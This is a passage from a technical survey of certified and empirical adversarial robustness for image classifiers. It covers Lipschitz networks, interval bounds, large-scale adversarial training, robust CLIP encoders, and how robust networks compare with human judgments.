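| LipNeXt with synthetic images (2026) | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |

Much of the jump in the last row comes from training on synthetic images, which raised the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt from 73.2% to 79.2% at the usual radius, and BRONet from 70.6% to 78.3%. Without them, the certified accuracy of still larger LipNeXt networks fell, another case of robust overfitting. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) attributes the benefit to generated images being easier to classify on average, which lets training focus on images where the network can gain a large margin. Training on generated images alone worked worse than mixing them with real ones.

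### LipNeXt at two billion parameters

Until recently most Lipschitz networks had at most a few tens of millions of parameters, partly because it is expensive to keep matrices orthogonal during training. Earlier methods rebuilt each orthogonal matrix from unconstrained numbers at every step. Hu and colleagues start with an orthogonal matrix X and rotate it slightly at each step instead:

$$X\leftarrow X\,e^{A},\qquad A^{\mathsf T}=-A .$$

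For any A of this form, e^A is orthogonal, so X remains orthogonal. In two dimensions, with −θ and θ off the diagonal of A, e^A is a rotation by the angle θ. Computing the exponential exactly is slow, but the rotations in training are small, so a few terms of the series I + A + A²/2 + … are enough. For θ = 0.01, using only the first three terms changes lengths by about one part in a billion. These errors add up, so once per epoch the method replaces X with the nearest exactly orthogonal matrix.

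LipNeXt also has no convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution, with the image edges wrapped around, preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and may flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one pixel, in four directions, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Without these shifts, its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was almost 20 points lower.

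On ImageNet, a LipNeXt with two billion parameters reached 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. BRONet, with 86 million parameters, had already reached 37.6% certified accuracy without synthetic images and 40.7% with them. LipNeXt used no synthetic images on ImageNet, so 3.6 points is the fairer estimate of its gain. For a radius of 1.0, Hu and colleagues trained a separate two-billion-parameter network, which reached 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy. The earlier Lipschitz network in their comparison reached 14.2% certified accuracy, but with only 51 million parameters.

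Smoothing certified 37% of images at this radius in 2019, with a much smaller network, and 54% in 2022. Lipschitz networks thus remain far behind smoothing on large photographs at larger radii, but they can certify an image with one pass through the network instead of thousands.

Further scaling should help somewhat. In tests on 400 ImageNet classes at a radius of 1.0, making the network four times as wide raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Making the network four times as deep, from 32 to 128 layers, raised accuracy only from 26.2% to 26.8%.

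These proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, so a proof about the mathematical function may not hold for the program that computes it. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) describes a certifier that allows for rounding errors. It rejects a network if, in any layer, the number of inputs times the relative rounding error reaches 1, because its bounds then become useless. In 16-bit floating point the relative error is 1/2,048, so the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image already exceed the limit. Hu and colleagues train in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with an even larger rounding error. This does not make their certificates wrong, since rounding errors mostly cancel and software often keeps sums in a more precise format.

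### Interval bounds for ℓ∞

Smoothing and ordinary Lipschitz networks work best in the ℓ2 norm. The ℓ∞ norm gives each colour value its own range, which suits a method called interval bound propagation. Take one neuron that computes

$$z=2x_1-x_2-0.5,$$

with inputs x₁ = 0.50 and x₂ = 0.40, so that z = 0.10. If each input may change by 0.03, x₁ lies between 0.47 and 0.53, and x₂ between 0.37 and 0.43. The highest possible z combines the largest x₁ with the smallest x₂ and is 0.19. The lowest is 0.01. In general, a neuron in the first layer with weights w has the range

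$$w\cdot x+b\;\pm\;\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i| .$$

The output ranges of one layer become the input ranges of the next. The image has a certificate if, after the last layer, the lower end of the range for the correct class's lead over each other class is above zero.

Interval bounds take little compute to calculate, but they are loose because they treat the inputs of each neuron as independent. Suppose two neurons both output the same pixel value, between 0.4 and 0.6, and a third subtracts one from the other. The result is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. In a deep network, these errors compound until the ranges are too wide to prove robustness.

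Slower verifiers narrow the ranges by splitting the problem. If a ReLU unit's input might be positive or negative, the verifier treats the two cases separately, and the unit is linear in each. Twenty such units can require about a million cases. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) limits the verifier to ten minutes per image.

The alternative, certified training, is to train networks for which simple bounds are narrow. It minimises an upper limit on the loss, computed from those bounds, instead of the worst loss that an attack can find. Crude interval bounds gave better networks than more precise bounds did, because the resulting loss is smoother and easier to minimise.

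RobustBench lists one network of this kind, a five-layer network from 2020 with 44.73% clean accuracy. Its designers proved that its robust accuracy at 8/255 is at least 32.24%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 32.64%. The true robust accuracy must lie between these two figures, which differ by 0.4 points, or 40 test images.

Newer methods combine an attack with the bounds. One of them, CC-IBP, computes the correct class's lead under a PGD attack and the lowest lead that interval bounds allow, and trains on a weighted average:

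$$(1-\alpha)\,\text{lead}_{\text{attack}}+\alpha\,\text{lead}_{\text{interval}} .$$

If the leads are 1.0 and −3.0, the average is −1.0 for α = 0.5 and 0.96 for α = 0.01. De Palma uses 0.5 at a bound of 8/255 and 0.01 at 2/255, where more can be left to the verifier after training. His addition, CC-Dist, also trains the network to imitate the internal features of an adversarially trained one. At 2/255 this raised both clean and certified accuracy. At 8/255, over six training runs, clean accuracy rose by about one percentage point and certified accuracy hardly changed.

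| Method | Clean | Certified at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Verified model on RobustBench (2020) | 44.73% | 32.24% |
| Interval bounds with improved initialisation | 48.94% | 34.97% |
| CC-IBP | 54.46% | 35.42% |
| CC-Dist (2026) | 55.13% | 35.52% |
| SortNet (2022) | 54.84% | 40.39% |

De Palma tuned the training settings on the test images, as is common in this field, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

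SortNet, the leader in this table, is a Lipschitz network built for the ℓ∞ norm. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) proves that standard Lipschitz networks cannot achieve good ℓ∞ certificates on some datasets, however they are trained. Each neuron in a SortNet adds an offset to every input, takes absolute values, sorts them by size, and forms a weighted sum whose weights have absolute values adding up to at most 1. If every input changes by at most ε, each sorted value and the weighted sum also change by at most ε, so each layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the ℓ∞ norm. An attack can therefore lower the top score and raise its rival by at most ε each, which makes the certified radius half the gap between them.

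*Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) used generated images to raise SortNet's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 41.78%, 1.4 points above the published figure. On CIFAR-100, certified accuracy nearly doubled, from 9.2% to 17.28%. Part of the CIFAR-10 gain came from removing dropout, a standard technique against overfitting that the generated images made unnecessary. Without generated images, removing dropout lowered certified accuracy from 39.72% to 37.44%.

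### Why is the proved figure so much lower than the tested one?

At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the proved accuracy of 41.78% is 9.5 points above the 2020 network's but 32 points below the best tested accuracy, 73.71%. The 41.78% and 73.71% figures come from different networks, and the tested network is much larger and was trained on far more images. The gap therefore does not mean that attacks are missing adversarial examples for 32% of the images.

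De Palma provides a better comparison, since he trained the same seven-layer design in both ways:

| Training | Clean | Under AutoAttack | Certified, first 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| Certified (CC-Dist) | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |

The verifier certified none of 500 images for the adversarially trained network, although about 40% of them probably withstand AutoAttack. Some or all of those may be robust, since failing to certify an image doesn't show that an adversarial example exists. Often the verifier just ran out of time. For the certified network, the verifier certifies nearly as many images as withstand the attack.

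In this design, training for provability lowered clean accuracy by 23 points and accuracy under attack by about five. This suggests that most of the 32-point gap between the best networks probably exists because provable networks are weaker classifiers, not because attacks remain undiscovered, though the evidence comes from small networks. No proof sets a useful lower limit for the 73.71% model, so confidence in its score rests on the fact that stronger attacks have not lowered it much.

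Comparing results across norms is even more misleading. LipNeXt's certified 81.7% on CIFAR-10 looks better than 73.71%, but its bound is an ℓ2 length of 0.14, while changes within 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm can have an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74, about 12 times as much. An ℓ2 certificate with radius r covers every ℓ∞ perturbation up to r/√3072:

| Certified ℓ2 radius | Largest ℓ∞ bound it fully covers |
|---|---|
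| 0.14 (36/255) | 0.65/255 |
| 0.5 | 2.3/255 |
| 1.74 | 8/255 |

At 36/255 the certificate does not even cover a one-level change to every colour value. To certify a radius of 1.74 by smoothing with σ = 0.5, about 99.97% of the noisy copies would have to agree. The original smoothing method certified 43% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.5 and 22% at 1.0, according to *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*. Conversely, an ℓ∞ certificate at 8/255 covers ℓ2 perturbations only up to 0.031, because a larger one could change a single colour value by more than 8/255.

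Even in the ℓ2 norm, the certified accuracy of Lipschitz networks is far below the best accuracy measured under attack. LipNeXt has 55.8% certified accuracy at a bound of 0.42, whereas the top model in Bunzel's list kept 87.28% accuracy under AutoAttack at the larger bound of 0.5. Even if the AutoAttack score is a few points too high, the gap is more than 25 points.

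## Do the gains hold for large images, pretrained models and other kinds of attack?

Robust accuracy has also roughly doubled on ImageNet, though with perturbations limited to 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 bound. It rose from about 30% for a ResNet-50 released in 2019 to about 60% for the best leaderboard entry of 2023, and a network trained on a billion images has since reached 71.0%. The gains carry over only partly to other norms and larger perturbations. Adversarial training usually makes a classifier worse at handling most kinds of ordinary change, such as blur or an unusual viewpoint.

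Two comparisons, both using AutoAttack, cover most of this period. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) tested its own and earlier networks on the 5,000 images that the leaderboard uses. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) used 1,000 randomly chosen images.

| Network | Parameters | Clean | Robust at 4/255 | Test images |
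|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (2019) | 26 million | 63.4% | 30.9% | 1,000 |
| ResNet-50, newer training (2021) | 26 million | 67.44% | 35.54% | 5,000 |
| XCiT-L12 (2022) | 104 million | 73.76% | 47.60% | 5,000 |
| ConvNeXt-B with a convolutional stem (2023) | 89 million | 75.18% | 56.28% | 5,000 |
| Swin-L (2023) | 197 million | 79.7% | 62.3% | 1,000 |

The 1,000 images seem easier than the leaderboard's 5,000. At least seven networks appear in both comparisons, and each scores about 1 to 4 points higher on the smaller set. The Swin-L scores 59.56% on the leaderboard's images.

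MeanSparse nominally raised that record to 59.64%, a difference of four images. That is too small to count as an improvement, given that a later attack lowered MeanSparse's accuracy by two percentage points in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table.

### New networks and a better start

The networks at the bottom of the table belong to newer families than the ResNet. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches and combines information from all of them using a mechanism called attention. Swin is a transformer that works at several resolutions, ConvNeXt is a modernised convolutional network, and XCiT mixes ideas from transformers and convolutional networks.

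Singh and colleagues made three changes to how such networks learn. The first was to the stem, the part that processes the raw pixels. A standard ConvNeXt cuts the image into separate 4-by-4-pixel squares. They replaced this step with two small convolutions, so each output depends on a 7-by-7-pixel region that overlaps its neighbours. For a ViT, whose patches are 16 by 16 pixels, they used four convolutions.

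Next, they started adversarial training from a classifier already trained on ImageNet in the ordinary way. That classifier has no robustness, but it is a much better starting point than random weights. It also made possible the third change, heavy augmentation with methods such as MixUp and CutMix. When they tried this on a ConvNeXt with random starting weights, training failed.

These are the results for ConvNeXt-T, which has 29 million parameters. All training used ℓ∞ attacks at 4/255. The ℓ2 tests used a bound of 2, and the ℓ1 tests limited the sum of the changes to 75.

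| Training, each row adding to the last | Patch stem: ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Convolutional stem: ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, light augmentation, 50 epochs | 37.1% | 28.9% | 8.8% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 18.6% |
| Pretrained start | 41.6% | 42.4% | 18.9% | 42.2% | 42.4% | 19.7% |
| Heavy augmentation | 46.5% | 38.1% | 14.9% | 47.5% | 47.8% | 24.6% |
| 300 epochs | 48.6% | 38.0% | 14.9% | 49.5% | 48.4% | 24.5% |

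Together the changes added 12.4 points of ℓ∞ robustness without a larger network or any extra images. The stem accounts for less than a point of that gain in the final row, but it adds about ten points under each of the other two norms. With the patch stem, heavy augmentation improved ℓ∞ robustness but reduced ℓ2 robustness. The stem improved ℓ∞ robustness more in a small ViT, raising the final score from 44.0% to 48.1%.

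A stronger training attack accounts for little of the improvement. Adversarial training on ImageNet usually uses only one to three attack steps per image because each step takes a lot of compute. In a 50-epoch run, going from one step to two raised robust accuracy from 46.4% to 47.5%, and in the 300-epoch run a third step added 0.7 points.

Liu and colleagues reached similar conclusions about augmentation using a different network, Swin-S, which scored 48.7% without any of the usual aids. RandAugment, which applies random distortions, raised this to 49.7%, and MixUp then raised it to 54.9%. Label smoothing, which trains the network towards less than complete certainty, added 0.5 points, and weight averaging added 0.2. On 1,000 images, those last two gains amount to five and two images, so only the MixUp gain is large enough to rely on.

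Starting from a pretrained model probably saves training time more than it raises the final score. Singh and colleagues gained 4.5 points on ConvNeXt-T from a pretrained start, with 50 epochs of adversarial training. Liu and colleagues trained a Swin-B for much longer and got 57.4% with pretraining and 57.3% without. Their pretrained model, which used the larger ImageNet-21K collection, had already reached competitive robustness by the hundredth epoch.

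Larger networks scored higher. After the same 50 epochs of training, ConvNeXts with convolutional stems scored 47.5% with 29 million parameters, 52.4% with 50 million and 54.4% with 89 million. The choice between attention and convolution made less difference. In Liu's tests, Swin beat ConvNeXt by 0.5 to 2.2 points at each of three sizes, but in Singh's, the best ConvNeXt beat the best ViT by 1.6 points. Both newer designs are well ahead of ResNets, but some of that lead comes from training. Liu's ResNet-101, which scored 42.2%, had a shorter training schedule and weaker augmentation than Liu's ConvNeXts.

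Singh and colleagues also improved accuracy under attack by enlarging the test images. Their ConvNeXt-B, trained on images of 224 by 224 pixels, went from 56.1% to 57.3% when they tested it at 256 by 256, and its clean accuracy also rose by a point. This is surprising, because an attacker who may change every colour value by 4/255 has more values to change in a larger image. Above about 288 pixels, that advantage began to outweigh the benefit of enlarging the images.

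### Adversarial training on a billion images

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) introduces AdvXL, which makes web-scale adversarial training computationally feasible by splitting it into two stages. The first stage uses little compute and covers most of the training, and the second is shorter and more intensive. A network with one billion parameters, trained on one billion images, reached 71.0% ℓ∞ robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack.

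The score is a fair measure of what adversarial training can now achieve, because the attack and the classification task match those of the other ImageNet results. The method itself can't be judged fairly from this score, since the network is five times as large as the Swin-L and was trained on roughly 800 times as many different images as ImageNet contains. A collection that large may also include near copies of ImageNet's test photographs, which came from the web too. The leaderboard's record was still 59.56% in mid-2024, so AdvXL was not listed then.

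Still, a lead of more than 11 points is far too large to be sampling error, which is about 0.6 points on 5,000 images. The lead fits the CIFAR-10 finding that more data and larger networks raise robustness together. It also carried over to attacks not used in training. Wang reports gains of about 14 points under ℓ2 attacks and 13 under ℓ1 attacks over the best earlier networks trained only against ℓ∞ attacks. If those earlier networks were the best in Singh's comparison, AdvXL scores near 70% under ℓ2 attacks and 46% under ℓ1 attacks.

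### Image encoders for vision-language models

Many systems that answer questions about pictures use CLIP, an image encoder trained on captioned pictures. The encoder turns a picture into lists of numbers, which a language model processes along with the user's question. An attacker who can perturb the picture can change these numbers and so change the answer.

Ordinary adversarial training does not suit such an encoder well, because it trains for one fixed set of classes. Liu and colleagues adversarially trained CLIP's image encoder on ImageNet. The resulting ViT-B had 42.8% robust accuracy, compared with 49.7% for the same design trained from scratch. They think adversarial training largely rebuilt the encoder and erased what it had learned from captions.

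In 2024 Christian Schlarmann and colleagues avoided this in *Robust CLIP* by making the original encoder the target. If φ₀ is the original encoder and φ the one being trained, the problem is

$$\min_{\varphi}\;\mathbb E_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|\varphi(x+\delta)-\varphi_0(x)\big\|_2^2\Big].$$

The attack searches for the perturbation that moves the new encoder's output furthest from the original encoder's output for the clean picture, and training then reduces that distance. This requires no labels or captions. Because the outputs for clean pictures stay close to the old ones, the new encoder can replace CLIP inside an existing vision-language model without retraining the language model. Schlarmann's team trained encoders at perturbation bounds of 2/255 and 4/255 and tested them on captioning and question answering. These encoders kept more of CLIP's general ability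 than those from an earlier method that fine-tuned with ImageNet labels, but performance on clean pictures still fell somewhat.

*Double Visual Defense* (2025) uses adversarial training from the start, while the encoder learns from captioned web images, and again when the complete model learns to follow instructions about pictures. It reports robustness gains over earlier models of about 20 points on ImageNet classification, 30 on captioning and 20 on question answering. As with AdvXL, much of the gain may come from the amount of data and computation. Robustness tests are also harder to standardise for these models than for classifiers, because an attacker can aim for any wrong answer or for one chosen sentence.

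### Larger perturbations and other norms

Robustness falls gradually as the attack bound grows past the one used in training. Singh and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt-B at 4/255. It classified 75.9% of unaltered images correctly, and its accuracy under attack was 66.9% at 2/255, 56.1% at 4/255, 43.8% at 6/255 and 30.4% at 8/255. An XCiT-L trained at 8/255 from the beginning reached 28.7% at that bound, so a better network helped more than training at the bound used in the test.

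Another 25 epochs of training at 8/255, the usual bound for CIFAR-10, raised ConvNeXt-B's robust accuracy on ImageNet at that bound to only 33.2% and lowered its clean accuracy to 71.7%. Training at a very large bound also lowers robust accuracy at small ones. Liu and colleagues found that a ResNet-152 trained at 16/255 scored 41.0% at 4/255, compared with 46.7% for one trained at 4/255, although the network trained at 16/255 did better at 8/255.

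Singh's team then fine-tuned the network on CIFAR-10, where it reached 93.55% clean and 58.17% robust accuracy at 8/255. Its clean accuracy is almost as high as that of the model with the record robust accuracy of 73.71%, but its robust accuracy is about the same as that of the best WideResNet-34-10 trained without extra images. ImageNet pretraining therefore improved robustness much less than training on hundreds of millions of synthetic CIFAR-like images. The team had not tuned this step much and expected further gains.

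A change of norm can matter more than a larger bound. A 224-by-224 picture has 150,528 colour values, so changing all of them by 4/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 6.1, three times the ℓ2 bound of 2. An ℓ2 attacker can instead move four values across their whole range, and an ℓ1 attacker with a bound of 75 can do that to 75 values. These are results for networks trained only against ℓ∞ attacks:

| Network | ℓ∞, 4/255 | ℓ2, 2 | ℓ1, 75 |
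|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (2021) | 35.54% | 18.16% | 3.90% |
| ViT-S (2021) | 36.56% | 41.40% | 21.82% |
| ConvNeXt-B with convolutional stem | 56.28% | 49.40% | 23.60% |
| ViT-B with convolutional stem | 54.66% | 56.30% | 32.06% |

The first two networks are almost equally robust to the ℓ∞ attacks they were trained against, but the ViT-S keeps more than twice the accuracy of the ResNet-50 under ℓ2 attacks and more than five times under ℓ1 attacks. The ConvNeXt-B is more robust than the ViT-B to ℓ∞ attacks but less robust to ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks. A defender who expects ℓ2 or ℓ1 attacks would therefore choose the wrong network by relying on a leaderboard of ℓ∞ robustness. Singh and colleagues could not explain why the convolutional stem helps so much against attacks in norms not used in training.

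Adversarial patches are even further from the training conditions. The attacker can change a small area of the picture by any amount, for example by putting a sticker on an object. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 colour values, and changing each by its full range gives an ℓ2 length of 55. That is far outside every bound in the table, so none of these scores measures how a network would respond to a patch.

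### Training against several norms at once

An obvious remedy is to generate a perturbation under each norm during training, then train on either the one with the highest loss or the average loss over all of them. If the losses for one image are 1.2 under ℓ∞, 0.9 under ℓ2 and 2.5 under ℓ1, the first method trains only on the ℓ1 example, and the second uses the average loss of 1.53. Both methods take about three times as many attack computations as training against one norm.

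The ℓ2 attack may be partly redundant. Take a linear classifier with weights w whose correct class leads by m. The largest reduction in that lead is ε∞‖w‖₁ for an ℓ∞ attacker, ε₁‖w‖∞ for an ℓ1 attacker and ε₂‖w‖₂ for an ℓ2 attacker, where ε∞, ε₁ and ε₂ are their bounds. For any list of weights,

$$\|w\|_2^2\;\le\;\|w\|_1\,\|w\|_\infty .$$

If the classifier withstands the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attackers, both reductions are smaller than m, so no ℓ2 perturbation shorter than √(ε∞ε₁) can change the answer. With bounds of 4/255 and 75, this length is about 1.08, a little over half the ℓ2 bound in the tests. Deep networks are not linear, so this is only a reason to expect that two norms may be nearly as good as three for them.

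According to Singh and colleagues, a network trained against several norms is less robust to each of them than a network trained against that norm alone. It has to correctly classify a larger and more awkwardly shaped set of perturbed images. A defender who knows the likely attack therefore does better by training for it specifically.

### Ordinary changes to a photograph

Changes that nobody has optimised against the classifier should be easier to withstand. Liu and colleagues tested 55 ImageNet models on collections of altered or unusual pictures, and found that adversarial training lowered average accuracy for nearly every design. These are the results for their largest ConvNeXt:

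| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet photographs | 84.3% | 78.1% |
| Photographs that an ordinary ResNet-50 gets wrong | 41.3% | 14.1% |
| Unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints | 27.1% | 17.7% |
| Viewpoints chosen to cause mistakes | 22.0% | 12.8% |
| Noise, blur, weather and similar damage (score relative to AlexNet) | 55.4% | 40.7% |
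| Art and cartoons | 53.5% | 59.4% |
| Black-and-white sketches | 40.1% | 45.1% |
| Pictures with the texture of another image | 23.9% | 25.2% |

The adversarially trained network is six points behind on standard photographs, and most of its other losses are larger. It does better only in the last three rows, where the picture's style or texture has changed but the object's shape remains. Liu and colleagues also filtered the images by spatial frequency and found that adversarially trained networks depend more on low frequencies, which carry broad shapes, and less on fine detail. This helps them recognise a sketch of a dog but is of little help when the dog appears from an odd angle.

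ViTs were the exception, with adversarial training raising a ViT-B's average over all ten collections from 35.8% to 39.1%. But the baseline ViT-B was weak. It was trained only on ImageNet, and a ViT-B pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21K averaged 51.9% without adversarial training. For ordinary changes, more varied data helped much more than adversarial training.

### Scale without adversarial training

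*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, by Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), looks at how far this can go. They tested 36 models with between 20 million and 2.9 billion parameters, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. None of the 36 had adversarial training. The six kinds of alteration were:

- random shifts in hue, saturation, contrast or brightness;
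- partly transparent geometric masks like those in some CAPTCHAs;
- a second family of masks, with adjustable shapes and colours;
- manipulations that use objects from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs;
- noise, blur and other damage;
- artistic versions of the objects.

The alterations could be any size, provided that people could still recognise the picture, and they used no information about the model. They are therefore much weaker than white-box attacks, and most are not adversarial examples in the strict sense. The measure was the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that the model misclassifies after the alteration, averaged over the six kinds.

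Against the number of training images D alone, the fitted trend is

$$\text{success rate}=55.53-3.16\log_{10}D ,$$

in percentage points. This predicts about 36% for a model trained on 1.2 million images and 23% for one trained on 22 billion. However, the models with the most data also tend to be the largest. When Zimmerli and colleagues included the number of parameters N as well, they got

$$\text{success rate}=137.67-0.46\log_{10}D-12.53\log_{10}N .$$

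Here the success rate is 12.5 points lower for models with ten times as many parameters, but only half a point lower for models trained on ten times as many images. Even the increase from 1.2 million images to 22 billion corresponds to a drop of only two points. These are correlations across models that differ in many other ways, so they do not show the effect of enlarging a model while keeping everything else the same.

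Some models deviate widely from the trend. DINOv2-G, which learned without labels from 142 million carefully selected images, had the lowest attack success rate at 10.3%, about ten points below the second formula's prediction for its size and data. Two large SigLIP models nearly matched it, but were trained on roughly 155 times as many images. Swinv2-L, with 198 million parameters and 14 million training images, had a rate of 16.8%, while many CLIP models with far more data did worse. Zimmerli and colleagues attribute this to the poor quality of captioned web images. That is plausible, but DINOv2 differs from CLIP in its training method as well as its data.

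The type of training seemed to matter less. Success rates averaged 27.9% for models trained to match pictures with text, 28.4% for those trained without labels and 34.3% for those trained with labels. The last group includes several small models.

Zimmerli and colleagues also fine-tuned an ordinary ResNet-50 on pictures covered with masks. It became robust to masks of new shapes, sizes and rotations, but not new colours. Adversarial training has the same limitation with unseen norms. Six people who classified masked pictures from ten classes were right more than 93% of the time at every level of opacity. At the highest opacity, even the best models misclassified about 13% of pictures that people got right.

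None of this shows that scale protects against an attacker who can use the model's gradients. In Liu's tests, ordinary networks were much less robust to AutoAttack than adversarially trained ones. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K made ViTs somewhat more resistant and Swin transformers less so. A model can learn to handle masks and blur very well and still be fooled by small, optimised perturbations.

### Do robust networks sort pictures as people do?

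Adversarial training constrains a network only near its training images. Farther away, the network may draw the line between two classes in a very different place from where people would. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, looked for such differences between people and four ImageNet networks trained at 4/255: a ResNet-101, a ViT-B, a ConvNeXt-L and a Swin-L.

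They made pictures on which two robust networks confidently disagree.

1. Choose two networks, f and g, and two classes, A and B, such as lion and golden retriever.
2. Generate candidate pictures with BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet.
3. Search the generator's inputs for a picture x that minimises −log f(A | x) − log g(B | x), where f(A | x) is the probability that f gives to class A and g(B | x) the probability that g gives to class B.
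4. Show the picture to people and ask which of the two classes it belongs to.

If f gives "lion" a probability of 0.9 and g gives "golden retriever" 0.9, the objective is 0.21. If g gives "golden retriever" 0.1 instead, the objective is 2.41, so the search favours pictures on which both networks are confident. The search needs no gradients, so gradient masking cannot make it fail. Starting from the generator also keeps the pictures object-like, whereas earlier attempts that altered pixels directly often did not.

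The search produced 1,008 pictures across eight classes. Sixty people took part, and ten judged each picture. A person's answer matched the majority view of the other nine 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Each network matched people's answers only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the pictures made to target it. The networks did no better on pictures that all ten people had put in the same class.

The two networks disagree about every picture and people choose between the same two answers, so each human answer matches exactly one network and the four scores must average about 50%. The finding is that no network did clearly better than the others, as one would have if its categories were close to people's.

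The more informative test used 17 other robust networks from the leaderboard that had not been used to make the pictures. The networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The test is still somewhat harsh, since pictures chosen because two robust networks disagree probably expose weaknesses that other robust networks share. But the 14-point gap is much larger than the margin of error of about two points.

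Reznik and colleagues found that the 17 networks' agreement with people did not correlate significantly with clean accuracy, accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack or network size. With so few networks, all from near the top of the leaderboard, only a strong correlation would have shown up.

The study included no ordinarily trained networks for comparison, so it cannot show whether adversarial training brings a network's categories closer to people's. Tal Golan, one of its authors, and others had tested this in 2020 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They showed people pictures that a robust network and an ordinary one classified differently, and people's answers tended to match the robust network's.
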